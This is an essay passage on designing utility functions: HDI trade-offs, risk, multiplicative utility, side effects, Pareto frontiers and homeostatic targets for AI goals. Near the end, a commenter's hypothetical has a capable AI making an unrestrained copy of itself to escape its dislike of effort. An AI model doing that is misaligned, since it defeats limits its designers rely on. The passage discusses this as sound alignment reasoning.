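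Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three scores. It is now their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has the same arithmetic mean as one with 0.7 on all three, but a lower geometric mean (0.62 compared with 0.70). In the family of curves, UNDP moved from γ = 0 to γ = 1.

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, the World Bank economist Martin Ravallion acknowledged that the change dropped the assumption of perfect substitutability, under which a gain in one score makes up for an equal loss in another, however low the second already is. But he warned that most users would probably not notice that the new index also gave longevity much less implicit weight in poor countries, relative to rich ones.

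The effect follows from the formula. Write L for life expectancy, E for the education score and Y for income. Taking logarithms turns the geometric mean into a sum:

ln HDI = ⅓ [ ln((L − 20)/65) + ln E + ln(ln(Y/100)/ln 750) ].

The 750 is 75,000 divided by 100. An extra year of life expectancy raises ln HDI at a rate of 1/(3(L − 20)), and an extra dollar raises it at a rate of 1/(3Y ln(Y/100)). Dividing the rate for a year by the rate for a dollar gives the exchange rate, the income that counts for as much as one year of life:

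Y ln(Y/100) / (L − 20).

With an arithmetic mean and the same limits, an extra year of life expectancy would be worth Y × ln 750 / 65, or about 10% of income in every country. The table compares the values under the two means for a hypothetical poor country and a hypothetical rich one, both with round numbers, and for Benin and Kuwait. Benin's figures come from the technical notes and Kuwait's from UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025).

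| Country | Life expectancy | Income per person | Income equal to one year of life, geometric mean | The same, arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor example | 60 | $1,000 | $58 | $102 |
| Benin | 60.8 | $3,806 | $339 | $388 |
| Kuwait | 80.4 | $56,612 | $5,941 | $5,766 |
| Rich example | 82 | $60,000 | $6,191 | $6,111 |

Most of the gap between $58 and $6,191 is reasonable. An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a year of life should be worth fewer dollars where people are poor. The arithmetic mean produces a gap of 60 to 1 for the same reason. Ravallion's criticism applies to the extra gap created by the geometric mean, which lowers the value of a year of life from 10% of income to under 6% in the poor country but leaves it at about 10% in the rich one.

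The same effect appears when no dollar values are involved. An extra year of life expectancy raises Benin's HDI by 0.0042 and Kuwait's by 0.0047. An arithmetic mean would raise both by 0.0051. The HDI uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the health score by the other two, so a year of life adds less where schooling and income are low. These differences are small, but so are changes in the index. According to UNDP, the global HDI rose by just 0.001 in 2025.

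The exchange rate depends heavily on the lower limits but not on the upper limits of 85 years and $75,000, which only multiply the index by a constant under a geometric mean. UNDP justifies the $100 minimum for income by pointing to subsistence and non-market production that official figures miss. If the minimum were $10, a year of life in the poor country would be worth $115 instead of $58, although choosing either minimum requires no view about the value of life.

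In Benin, one more year of schooling for the average adult counts for as much in the index as $1,167 of income. That is nearly a third of what people there earn and more than three times the figure for a year of life. Critics object that the index values schooling at many times its economic return.

### Replies to Ravallion

Francisco Rodriguez defended the index. According to Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodriguez argued that trade-offs are not relevant to the HDI and that it is even "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion found this puzzling, since Rodriguez also agreed that the old index was deficient because it assumed constant trade-offs. Ravallion seems right, because anyone who rejects an index for assuming constant trade-offs has already accepted that trade-offs matter.

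A better defence would be that the HDI describes how countries are doing and nobody uses it to divide a budget. Some odd exchange rates do little harm in a league table, because countries often differ by more than any plausible correction, but they would mislead an optimiser, which acts on them at every step. If a government in the poor country maximised its HDI, it would turn down a health programme that added a year to life expectancy at a cost of $60 of income per person. Ravallion also had a reason to hold UNDP to the stricter standard that an optimiser needs. In VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, he concluded that "good intentions alone do not make for good measurement", after pointing out that twenty years of Human Development Reports had urged policymakers to value health highly.

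NYU DRI's *what the new hdi tells us about africa* answered the charge that the new HDI was biased against Africa by arguing that its results would be odd for an index with such a bias. Ravallion had proposed replacing the HDI with one of Satya Chakravarty's indices, which still allow only imperfect substitution. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agreed that these have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but found that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. He traced each fault to a particular axiom and showed how to build an index that avoids both faults.

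Zambrano's paradox suggests that a designer should test a utility function in two ways, since a function can pass one test and fail the other. One test is to ask people about small exchanges at many starting points, and the other is to ask them to rank outcomes that are far apart.

### The same curve sets attitudes to risk

So far every outcome has been certain. When outcomes are uncertain and the woman maximises expected utility, the curve used to balance her values also determines which gambles she accepts.

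Suppose a treatment will leave the woman with either 10 or 90 units of health, with equal probability, and nothing else changes. With a straight line, the treatment is as good as 50 units for certain. With a square root it is as good as 40, with a logarithm 30, and with the negative reciprocal 18. The more the curve bends, the more health she would give up to avoid the gamble. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook that contains the chapter on utility, explains that economists model risk aversion this way. A person who takes £100 for certain over a 20% chance of £1,000 may simply get less than five times as much additional utility from £1,000 as from £100.

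According to the textbook, this account is strange because the fact that money matters less to the rich has no obvious connection with risk. Someone could get less and less from each extra pound and still love the thrill of gambling, or value every pound equally and still dislike uncertainty. So the curve that gives the woman the right timetable may misrepresent her attitude to medical treatment. She might be happy with 64, 29 and 7 hours, which fit a square-root curve, and still prefer 35 units of health for certain to the treatment, a preference that a square-root curve rules out.

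Some attitudes to risk don't fit any utility curve. In a puzzle devised by Maurice Allais, people first choose between a 20% chance of £1,000 and a 19% chance of £1,200. They then choose between £1,000 for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of £1,000, a 19% chance of £1,200 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the chance of £1,200 in the first choice and the certain £1,000 in the second. But the second choice is the first with an 80% chance of £1,000 added to both options, which raises both expected utilities equally. An expected utility maximiser who takes the chance of £1,200 in the first choice therefore has to take it in the second as well, whatever their curve.

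The usual reply is that the outcomes are described incompletely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain £1,000 is more frustrating than getting nothing when that was likely anyway, and if people care about frustration, it belongs in the utility function. The same reply covers Mark Machina's example, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child directly. She cares about fairness, so the utility function needs a variable for how the child came to get the treat. This works, but it lengthens the list of value variables, and some of the new ones describe how an outcome came about.

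A different approach keeps the utilities and changes how the agent averages them. *Should we maximize the Geometric Expectation of Utility?*, a LessWrong post, imagines Alice and Bob, who agree on the utility of every outcome. Alice maximises the ordinary average, while Bob maximises the geometric one, which raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies the results. Bob behaves as if he were maximising the average logarithm of utility, but the post argues that this would be a strange description, since he and Alice agreed on the utilities beforehand. A commenter objected that utility means the function whose ordinary average a person's behaviour maximises, so Bob's utility is by definition the logarithm of the agreed value. The author replied that the post uses "utility" to mean how good an outcome is.

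The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects what a designer can conclude from a curve. A curve learned by asking how good various outcomes are doesn't determine how the agent should gamble, and one learned from choices between gambles may not show how good the outcomes are.

Logarithms protect the woman from mistakes in the size of a unit, but they create a further difficulty when she can't rule out zero. In the post's example of Bob, any chance of an outcome with zero utility makes the geometric average zero, however good the other outcomes are. Similarly, if the woman values health by its logarithm and every option carries some tiny risk of leaving her with none, all her options score minus infinity and the function can't rank them.

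### When good and bad luck coincide

Suppose the woman cares about health and friendship, and can choose between two coin tosses that will set each of them at 10 or 90. In the *matched* toss, both are 90 on heads and 10 on tails. In the *mixed* toss, health is 90 and friendship is 10 on heads, and the reverse on tails.

Many people would prefer the mixed toss, because it never leaves them both ill and lonely. An additive function can't express this preference. If health is worth u(h) and friendship is worth v(f), the matched toss has an expected utility of

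½[u(90) + v(90)] + ½[u(10) + v(10)],

and the mixed toss has an expected utility of

½[u(90) + v(10)] + ½[u(10) + v(90)].

These contain the same four terms, so they are equal whatever the curves and weights. If the curves bent more, she would be more averse to risk in health and in friendship, but she would still be indifferent between the two tosses, because an additive function depends only on the probabilities of each variable's values, taken separately.

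She can prefer one toss to the other without changing any of her choices among guaranteed outcomes. Compare ln x + ln y with xy, where x is health and y is friendship. Since ln x + ln y is the logarithm of xy, both functions rank guaranteed outcomes in the same order and divide any budget in the same way. But under xy, the matched toss averages 4,100 and the mixed toss only 900, so she strongly prefers the matched toss, even though it might leave her with little of both. She would even choose it over a guaranteed 50 units of each, which score 2,500. Under ln x + ln y, she is indifferent between the tosses and would rather have the 50 units of each than either toss.

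A third function, −1/(xy), also ranks risk-free outcomes in the same order, and with it she prefers the mixed toss. The earlier result that the outer power in the constant-elasticity-of-substitution family makes no difference to the best split therefore holds only when she knows what her hours will produce. When there is risk, a designer who has watched her divide her time still has to ask her about gambles on several values at once.

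UNDP's inequality-adjusted HDI is a practical example of this kind of indifference. It lowers a country's score when health, schooling or income is unevenly spread. Outlook India reported that the adjustment cut India's score from 0.700 to 0.490. UNDP measures the inequality in each dimension separately, by comparing the geometric mean across people with the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean would be zero if anyone had no schooling, so UNDP first adds a year to everyone's. Because the dimensions are measured separately, a country where the same people are poor, ill and unschooled can get the same score as one where different people have these problems. UNDP calls this the measure's main disadvantage. Correcting it would require a single survey that covers all three dimensions for each person, which many countries don't have.

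## Values that affect one another

The calculations so far assume that an hour spent on health affects friendship only by leaving one less hour for it. But pursuing one value can also affect another directly. A strip mine that produces energy also destroys trees as a side effect. Forest and energy can also be complements, since a forest may be worth more to people who have the fuel to heat a cabin in it. Other aims are directly opposed. If some people want a valley wild and others want it tamed, any success for one group is a failure for the other.

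Armstrong suggested that a budget with diminishing returns could capture "to some extent" how values affect one another. The extent differs for side effects, complements and opposed aims.

### Side effects as a higher price

Suppose an agent has a budget of 100 to split between energy and forest. Each unit of budget buys one unit of either, and the agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. If neither affected the other, the best split would be 50 and 50. If each unit of energy destroys half a unit of forest, an agent that ignores the damage still spends 50 on each but ends up with 50 units of energy and 25 of forest, for a utility of √50 + √25 = 12.07.

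An agent that counts the damage maximises

√e + √(100 − e − ½e),

where e is its spending on energy. It spends 26.7 on energy and 73.3 on forest. Of the forest spending, 13.3 replaces trees that energy production destroyed, so 60 units of forest remain and utility is 12.91. The difference looks small, but the agent that ignored the damage did no better than a careful agent with an eighth less to spend.

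If f is the forest that remains, the careful agent's options satisfy 1.5e + f = 100. This is a budget equation in which each unit of energy uses 1.5 units of the budget, one to produce it and half to replace the trees. The rule of equal marginal value per unit of budget still applies, with energy counted at 1.5 units. A tax on pollution works on the same principle.

So Armstrong's reply holds for damage that is proportional and that money can repair, provided the price includes that damage. Having a budget does not ensure that it does, since the careless agent also stayed within its budget. Diminishing returns do not protect the forest either when the damage is left out of the price. If each unit of energy destroyed a whole unit of forest, the 50–50 split would leave no forest and a utility of 7.07, when 12.25 was possible.

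### Where the price breaks down

Some losses are irreversible. Suppose 100 units of ancient forest are standing, each unit of energy destroys one of them, and the forest cannot be replaced. The agent then does best to spend 50 on energy and leave the other 50 of its budget unspent, for a utility of 14.14, compared with 10 if it spent everything on energy. Since the agent has money left over, its spending is limited by the standing forest, which acts as a second budget that cannot be replenished, rather than by competition for the first.

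Even when money can repair the damage, the energy price of 1.5 applies only while there is forest left to destroy. If the forest in the original example has a weight of ½, the agent's best plan at that price is to spend about 48 on energy and 52 on forest, for a utility of 9.57. But spending all 100 on energy gives a utility of 10, because once the forest has gone, more energy destroys nothing and its price falls back to 1. In the simpler model, the square root's infinite slope at zero guaranteed every value a share. It no longer does, because the damage from energy cancels out any small amount of planting.

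Thresholds cause a different problem. Suppose the forest has its full weight again and each unit of energy destroys half a unit of forest, but going beyond 20 units of energy lowers the water table and kills the remaining trees. The best plan is to stop at exactly 20, with 70 units of forest and a utility of 12.84. But at that point, another unit of energy seems to add 0.11 to utility and subtract 0.09. An agent that relied on those marginal figures would continue to 26.7 units of energy, lose the whole forest and end with a utility of 5.16.

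A second commenter on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* called this problem regime change, meaning that the relationship between variables changes after optimisation. Armstrong answered that if you expect such a change and include it in the utility, the agent becomes more conservative. The forest example supports this. Suppose the agent knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 20 and 40, with every point equally likely. The twenty-first unit of energy would gain it about 0.02, but would carry a one in twenty chance of losing a forest worth 8.4, an expected loss of 0.42, so the agent stops at 20. However, it will only be careful if it suspects there is a threshold, and a long record of small, steady damage gives it little reason to.

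### Friendship without fun

Armstrong remarks that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not equivalent to an ideal one. This is a claim about the value of friendship and fun, not their production, so it would be true even if they had separate budgets.

Let the ideal universe have one unit of each. With square roots, it scores 2 and the universe without fun scores √2, or 71% as much. Diminishing returns therefore put the universe without fun below the ideal, as Armstrong wanted, but perhaps not far enough. It scores the same as a universe with half a unit of each, and four units of friendship would fully make up for having no fun.

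Many people would say that no amount of friendship could make up for losing all fun. A value is *essential* if no gain in other values can make up for losing it completely. The table shows how close various functions come to making fun essential.

| Function | Equal amounts of both that are as good as two units of friendship and no fun | Friendship needed to replace all fun |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of straight lines | 1 | 2 |
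| Sum of square roots | 0.5 | 4 |
| Sum of curves with γ = 0.9 | 0.002 | 1,024 |
| Sum of logarithms, product or minimum | 0 | No amount |

Even steeply diminishing returns do not by themselves make a value essential. The curve with γ = 0.9 would not be safe for an agent powerful enough to multiply friendship by 1,024, though it may seem safe because nobody can do that today.

The functions in the last row treat a total loss the same way but differ in many other respects. Under the minimum, extra friendship has no value without extra fun, which is a stronger condition than most people would accept. The product and the sum of logarithms differ only in how they rank gambles, such as the coin tosses over health and friendship. But friendship and fun are *complements* only under the product, where each is worth more when there is more of the other. Under the sum of logarithms, an extra unit of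 fun adds the same utility however much friendship there is.

### When an additive function is enough

Some preferences rule out every additive function, even without any risk. Suppose someone values friendship plus fun plus whichever is smaller, because she likes a balance. Write (2, 6) for two units of friendship and six of fun. She is indifferent between (2, 2) and (1, 4), which both score 6, and between (1, 6) and (4, 2), which both score 8. If her utility were a(friendship) + b(fun) for some pair of curves a and b, then

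a(2) + b(2) = a(1) + b(4), and
a(1) + b(6) = a(4) + b(2).

Adding the equations and cancelling gives a(2) + b(6) = a(4) + b(4), so she would have to be indifferent between (2, 6) and (4, 4). But they score 10 and 12, so no choice of curves a and b can represent her preferences.

The requirement she violates is called the Thomsen condition. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, explain that an additive function of two variables needs both this condition and a weaker one, that her ranking of amounts of one variable does not depend on the level of the other.

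With three or more variables, the condition is instead *preferential independence*, which means that the ranking of combinations within any group of variables never depends on the fixed levels of the rest. Debreu (2013) gave the classic treatment in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, first published in 1960. If preferences are continuous, at least three variables affect them and preferential independence holds, an additive function can represent them. Someone violates preferential independence if she would pay £50 for a free evening when she is well but only £10 when she is ill, because her exchange rate between money and evenings depends on her health. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (2016) calls preferential independence "quite a strong condition" that people do not always meet in practice.

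Risk adds a further requirement, *additive independence*. Anyone who prefers the mixed coin toss to the matched one violates it. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) gives an example of the opposite preference, in which being healthy and wealthy is worth 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. An even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, while a gamble that makes all four outcomes equally likely has an expected utility of 2.

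### The multiplicative form

Preferences like these call for a function with an interaction term. The standard one is in Raiffa and Keeney (1975), *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, the manuscript of the best-known book on such decisions. Scale the curve for each variable, uᵢ, so that it runs from 0 at the variable's worst level to 1 at its best. Let kᵢ be the utility of having variable i at its best and everything else at its worst. Then

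1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ).

For two variables this becomes

U = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + kk₁k₂u₁u₂.

The constant k measures the interaction and is set so that U equals 1 when every variable is at its best. If the kᵢ add up to less than 1, k is positive and the variables are complements, worth more together than separately. If they add up to more than 1, k lies between −1 and 0 and the variables are substitutes. If they add up to exactly 1, k is zero and the function is additive. In Bacchus and Grove's example, dividing the utilities by 5 gives 0.4 for health alone and 0.2 for wealth alone, so k is 5.

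Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states when a person's preferences over three or more variables must take either the multiplicative or the additive form. It is enough for one variable, say health, to meet two conditions. The rate at which the person would trade health for any other variable must not depend on the remaining variables, and the person's choices among gambles on health alone must not depend on the levels of the others. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* points out that people can check such assumptions because each involves only two variables at a time, or gambles on just one.

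Both forms need one curve and one constant per variable, so a designer has to ask as many questions for the additive form as for the other. A designer who has measured the constants can test for additivity by checking whether they add up to 1.

Noto, Shiroiwa and colleagues measured these constants for health in Japan in *Development of a multiplicative, multi-attribute utility function and eight single-attribute utility functions* (2020). They divided health into eight attributes, including vision, hearing, emotion and pain, and asked 774 people to rate health states and choose between gambles on them. They worked with losses of utility, so each constant is the fraction of the total loss, from perfect health to the worst state, that occurs when only one attribute is at its worst. The eight constants added up to 4.50, whereas those of an additive function would add up to 1.

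The resulting function is almost a pure product. Vision at its worst level multiplies a person's score by 0.42, and hearing at its worst multiplies it by 0.54. Someone with both impairments and otherwise perfect health scores about 0.22, on a scale where death is 0. Adding the two losses instead would give a score slightly below 0. A separate group of 263 people rated 53 health states directly, and their ratings agreed reasonably well with the function (intraclass correlation 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement).

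*New findings from the time trade-off for income approach*, in the International Society for Quality of Life Research's *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference*, reports the same pattern for other measures of health. It says the evidence also tends to favour multiplying health and income over adding them, because extra wealth is worth more to people who are healthier and live longer.

Complementarity can uncomfortably favour people who are already better off. In the Japanese function, restoring sight from the worst level adds 0.58 to the score of someone who hears perfectly, but only 0.31 to the score of someone whose hearing is at its worst. A health service that maximised total scores would therefore treat the patient with perfect hearing first. The function may be a poor guide to who should get treatment, even if it describes quite accurately what people said about their own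 health.

The multiplicative form has a single k, so all pairs of variables have to be complements or all have to be substitutes. A more general form gives every group of variables its own constant, but the number of constants grows quickly. Keeney describes a study in which twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings by cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. These three variables needed eight constants, and eight variables could need 256. Multiplying also causes problems when utility is unbounded, because if one factor turns negative, improvements in the other variables lower utility. Fishburn and Keeney (1975), in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, show that if utility is unbounded both above and below, the additive form is the only one they study that avoids such reversals.

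As a middle course, Bacchus and Grove suggest adding up terms for groups of variables. If friendship and fun interact but neither interacts with the forest, the function can be f(friendship, fun) + g(forest). Groups can also overlap. For instance, work and travel may each interact with health, but not with each other once health is fixed. This seems the most practical way to fix the original proposal, since the designer has to study interactions only where there is reason to expect them.

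### Goals that harm each other

A cleaner way of producing energy would end the conflict between energy production and the forest, but other conflicts lie in the goals themselves. If some people want an abbey left as a ruin and others want it rebuilt, every restored wall advances the second aim and sets back the first, and a larger budget doesn't resolve the conflict.

Armstrong made a similar distinction in the discussion under his 2019 post. Two aims are "weakly" negative-sum if raising one makes the other harder to raise, and "strongly" negative-sum if raising one lowers the other. He wrote that diminishing returns reduce the impact of the weak kind but cannot solve the problem of the strong kind.

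If two values compete for a budget of 100 and each has diminishing returns, with utility equal to the square root of its share, a value that gets the whole budget has a utility of 10 and one that gets half has a utility of 7.07. An equal split therefore gives each value 71% of its maximum utility. Neither falls below its starting point, and a larger budget raises both.

Armstrong's example of opposed aims was maximising flourishing lives and negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering. Suppose n million new lives are worth √n to the first aim, and the suffering in each million counts as a loss of 0.1 for the second. An agent that maximises √n − 0.1n creates 25 million lives. Diminishing returns limit the number, since the agent would never stop if every million were worth as much as the first. But the second aim still scores 2.5 lower than if the agent had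 done nothing. If suffering counts ten times as much, the agent still creates 250,000 lives. No finite weight brings the number down to zero, because the square root is infinitely steep there, which is also why values that merely compete for resources each get a share.

The values in this example are only partly opposed, because negative utilitarians would not object if the agent could create lives without any suffering. The conflict would then be a side effect, which is worth checking for before treating two goals as irreconcilable.

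Armstrong's post also adds squares that affect both of the robot's possible reward functions. One gives 0.7 a turn to the likelier function and 0.5 to the other. At odds of 50.1% to 49.9%, its expected reward is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for a square that gives 1 to the likelier function alone. The robot therefore goes to the shared square, and both rewards increase even though returns are linear. In another version, a square gives 1.5 to the likelier function and takes 0.1 from the other. Its expected reward is 0.70, so the robot goes there and stays, reducing the other function's reward each turn.

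A commenter noticed that the harmful square has the higher total, 1.4 against 1.2, so the problem could not be a negative sum. Armstrong agreed that his wording had been wrong. The commenter suggested asking instead whether the best outcome for one function leaves the other worse off than some default, which Armstrong took to be making no effort on either. Even by this test, the harm in his example is mild, because a mirror-image square favours the other function. A robot that alternated between the two squares would leave both functions well above this default, apart from the time lost in moving.

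### The shape of the frontier

An agent's utility function and the Pareto frontier together determine whether it compromises between two values or maximises one at the expense of the other. For example, suppose the values x and y have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each can reach 10 if the other is 0. The frontier might bulge outward (x² + y² = 100), run straight (x + y = 10) or bend inward (√x + √y = √10). The table shows how much of x and y the agent chooses.

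| Frontier | Straight-line value | Square roots | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulges outward | 8.3 and 5.5 | 7.9 and 6.1 | 7.7 and 6.3 |
| Straight | 10 and 0 | 6.9 and 3.1 | 6 and 4 |
| Bends inward | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 3.6 and 1.6 |

If the frontier bulges outward, the best point is a compromise even when the value functions are linear. Square-root value functions still lead to an extreme if the frontier bends inward, because gaining the first bit of y means giving up so much x that the loss outweighs the gain, even though the marginal value of y is infinite at zero. Diminishing returns in value then produce a compromise only if they are stronger than the inward bend, which on this frontier requires γ above ½.

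Frontiers bend inward when activities interfere with each other at close quarters. For example, a building that is half library and half nightclub is bad at both. The same happens in the example of the forest with a threshold, where the best outcome was a compromise of 20 units of energy and 70 of forest, and the extremes were 100 of one and none of the other. If value is linear in each quantity and the weights are equal, the compromise scores 45 and either extreme scores 50. Under any other weights, at least one extreme still scores higher, because the compromise lies inside the straight line that joins the two extremes.

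Optimisation researchers call such a point *unsupported*, which *ParetoChat* (2026) defines as an efficient outcome that no weighted sum of the objectives can select. According to a theorem in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026), unsupported points cannot occur when the set of achievable outcomes, together with all worse outcomes, has no inward bends. If the set does bend inward, weighted sums may miss whole stretches of the frontier. When *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) gradually varied the weights on an inward-bending frontier, the solution stayed at one end and then jumped to the other. If an agent neglects the forest and its designer keeps raising the forest's weight, the outcome could therefore jump from no forest to no energy.

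Curved functions can reach these points. In the threshold example, the sum of square roots is 12.84 for the compromise and 10 for either extreme, so it selects the compromise. Engineers often use the weighted Tchebycheff method, which sets a target for every objective and minimises the largest weighted shortfall. With equal weights and targets of 100 for both energy and forest, it selects the same compromise. *Harmony Harness* (2026) uses this method to improve the software that surrounds AI agents, but notes that the method's advantage on inward bends matters only when the objectives conflict. In one of the paper's tests, the final round produced a design that was best on both objectives.

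An agent can sometimes change the frontier instead. If energy production damages only the forest next to it, the agent can spend 50 on energy in one valley and 50 on forest in another. It then has 50 units of each and a utility of 14.14, more than any plan that mixes the two in one place. Tossing a coin between all energy and all forest would give the same average amounts but an expected utility of only 10, because either outcome leaves one value with nothing.

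## Minimums, ceilings and absolute priorities

With square roots and logarithms, more of a variable always adds something, even if it is very little. A ninth hour of sleep also adds a little, but more sleep isn't always better, and sleeping twenty hours a day would be a reason to see a doctor. Half a course of antibiotics may be worth nothing. Some people hold that an innocent person's life outranks any amount of lesser benefits, so that no exchange rate between the two exists.

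### Targets instead of maximums

A variable *satiates* if, beyond a certain amount, more of it adds nothing. It has a *homeostatic target* if more than a certain amount does harm. The term comes from biology, where homeostasis is the way an organism keeps its temperature, water and other quantities within a healthy range. The independent researcher Roland Pihlakas wants AI systems to have goals of this kind. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, proposes a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the target:

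U = −[w₁(t₁ − x₁)² + … + wₙ(tₙ − xₙ)²],

where tᵢ is the target for variable i. The highest possible utility is zero, which the agent reaches when every variable is on target.

Suppose the woman dividing her time between health, friendship and knowledge has targets of 40, 30 and 20 hours, with the usual weights of 3, 2 and 1. If she has 100 hours, she meets every target and has ten hours left. If she has only 68, equalising marginal value means that weight times shortfall is the same for each variable, so she falls short by 4, 6 and 12 hours. With 40 hours, she spends 28 on health, 12 on friendship and none on knowledge. The squared penalty has a finite slope at zero hours, so a target does not guarantee a variable any share when time is scarce.

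Pihlakas argues for targets because some needs cannot substitute for one another. Eating twice the normal amount does not make up for having nothing to drink, although adding up linear utilities implies that it does. Too much food also harms the eater directly, even if it takes nothing away from her other aims. For money and protection against future risks, which are instrumental goals with no natural ceiling, he instead recommends diminishing returns, as economists do. He suggests that the difference arises because people can store such resources in advance but have to meet many bodily and emotional needs continually.

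This division leaves out final values that have no obvious ceiling. Someone who values knowledge for its own sake may think a civilisation should never stop learning, however much it knows. A designer who set a target for knowledge would impose a limit that this person rejects.

### Wrong targets and forced choices

A designer can also get a target wrong. Suppose the target for friendship is 60 hours when it should be 30. With 100 hours to divide, the agent that plans the woman's time now gives health 36, friendship 55 and knowledge 9. She sees her friends far more than she wants to and misses her targets for health and knowledge, although she had enough time to meet all three correct targets. Pihlakas acknowledges that a wrong target can harm variables whose own targets are right.

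If the mistaken target were 160 hours or more, the agent would spend all 100 hours on friendship. Pihlakas compares such a goal to a "negative utility monster", because it is always the furthest from being satisfied and so absorbs every resource. His remedy is triage, in which the agent gives up on some goals. The formula has no rule for when to do this, so someone has to add one.

Some choices are also all-or-nothing, as in the proverb Pihlakas cites about the hunter who chases two rabbits and catches neither. Even when an agent can eventually meet two needs, it may have to neglect one for a while. An agent that tried to keep hunger and thirst exactly equal at every moment would spend its time running between food and water.

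### What an agent does with the rest

According to Pihlakas, an agent whose targets are all met is content to stay idle. If it has to make 100 paperclips, it makes roughly 100 and stops. This follows from the formula if the agent knows how many paperclips there are. The value of more budget, λ, is then zero. But if it is unsure, its expected penalty is

(target − expected amount)² + variance.

An agent that expects exactly 100 paperclips can therefore still gain by reducing its uncertainty. Suppose the variance is 1/n after n counts. The returns diminish, but every further count still helps a little, so an agent with nothing else to do has no reason to stop. If each count also lowers utility by 0.0001, the agent stops after 100 counts.

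A commenter on Pihlakas's post argued that a dislike of effort may not restrain a capable AI, because it could make a copy of itself without that dislike and leave the copy to guard the paperclips. Pihlakas replied that the original would still be responsible for what the copy did, and that building walls around paperclips is only one instrumental goal among many, each with diminishing returns. The second point works while other goals still need resources, but it is weaker once they are satisfied, because nothing then competes with the walls.

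Recurring needs create another use for spare resources. Pihlakas gives the example of novelty, which a person can have enough of today and want again tomorrow. An agent responsible for meeting such needs over the next thousand years has a reason to stockpile, even if every daily target is modest.

The research organisation Forethought, in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), considers ceilings on the value of a whole civilisation. If value is proportional to resources and humanity could reach 20 billion galaxies, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Someone with this view would prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed excellent society confined to the solar system. Many people would find that choice fanatical, which is a reason to put a ceiling on value.

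However, a ceiling may make no practical difference if it applies to the value of the entire universe. The universe is probably so large that humanity can move its total value only a tiny way along the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. For example, the curve x/(x + 100) never exceeds 1. If the woman starts from zero, the hundredth hour adds about a quarter as much as the first. If a million units of each variable already exist, the hundredth hour adds only 0.02% less than the first. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, she then spends all her time on health, as she would if the curves were straight lines.

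The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The agent's choices near the ceiling then depend on how it combines good and bad. Suppose that, on a curve with a ceiling of 1, 5 units of good score 0.92, 10 units score 0.99, and one unit of bad scores −0.39. If the agent scores good and bad separately and adds the scores, 10 units of good with one of bad total 0.60, so it prefers 5 units of good with no bad. If it subtracts the bad before scoring, the first option has 9 units of net good and scores 0.99, so it prefers that option despite the bad.

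If good and bad things are scored separately, an agent close to the ceiling for good things gains almost nothing from more of them, so it uses its remaining resources to remove bad things. Forethought calculates that, if goods and bads count symmetrically and one excellent solar system is enough for a mostly great future, a single star system's worth of bad things could keep a universe-wide civilisation from being mostly great. Subtracting bads from goods before applying the ceiling avoids this problem but has its own uncomfortable implication that a future with a million galaxies of suffering, a million galaxies of equally weighty good and one excellent solar system would count as mostly great.

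Spare resources could also go into variety. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft theory of the value of populations, each experience adds value to its own type and to similar types, with diminishing returns and a ceiling for every region of similar experiences. Once a region is near its ceiling, an agent adds more value by creating a different kind of experience than by making another near-copy. Total achievable value also has a ceiling, so, as Forethought points out, no gamble with a tiny chance of success can have an arbitrarily high expected value.

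### Three ways to set a minimum

A minimum can be modelled as a *hard constraint*, which rules out every plan that falls below it. It can also be a *step*, which adds a fixed bonus for reaching the minimum, or a *steep penalty*, which grows with the shortfall.

Suppose the woman has square-root curves and needs 20 hours of study to keep a professional licence. Without this requirement, she would spend 7 of her 100 hours on study. The table shows how much she studies under each of three rules, which are a hard constraint, a bonus of 1, and a penalty equal to the square of the shortfall.

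| Treatment of the minimum | Hours of study out of 100 | Out of 30 | Out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 20 | 20 | No permitted plan |
| Bonus of 1 | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Squared penalty | 19.96 | 19.8 | 14.97 |

With 100 hours, the methods hardly differ. Reaching the minimum lowers the utility she gets from the three variables from 37.4 to 36.7, so any bonus above 0.7 is enough to make her reach it. With 30 hours, reaching it would lower that utility by more than a fifth, and she gives up the bonus. With 15 hours, she cannot reach it. The hard constraint then rules out every plan, while the penalty makes her spend all but two minutes on study.

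The right method depends on what happens below the minimum. If she loses the licence whether she studies for 1 hour or 19, the bonus describes her situation better, because the penalty gives credit for hours that don't help her keep it. If the minimum is for food, being slightly short is much better than having none, so a penalty that grows with the shortfall makes more sense.

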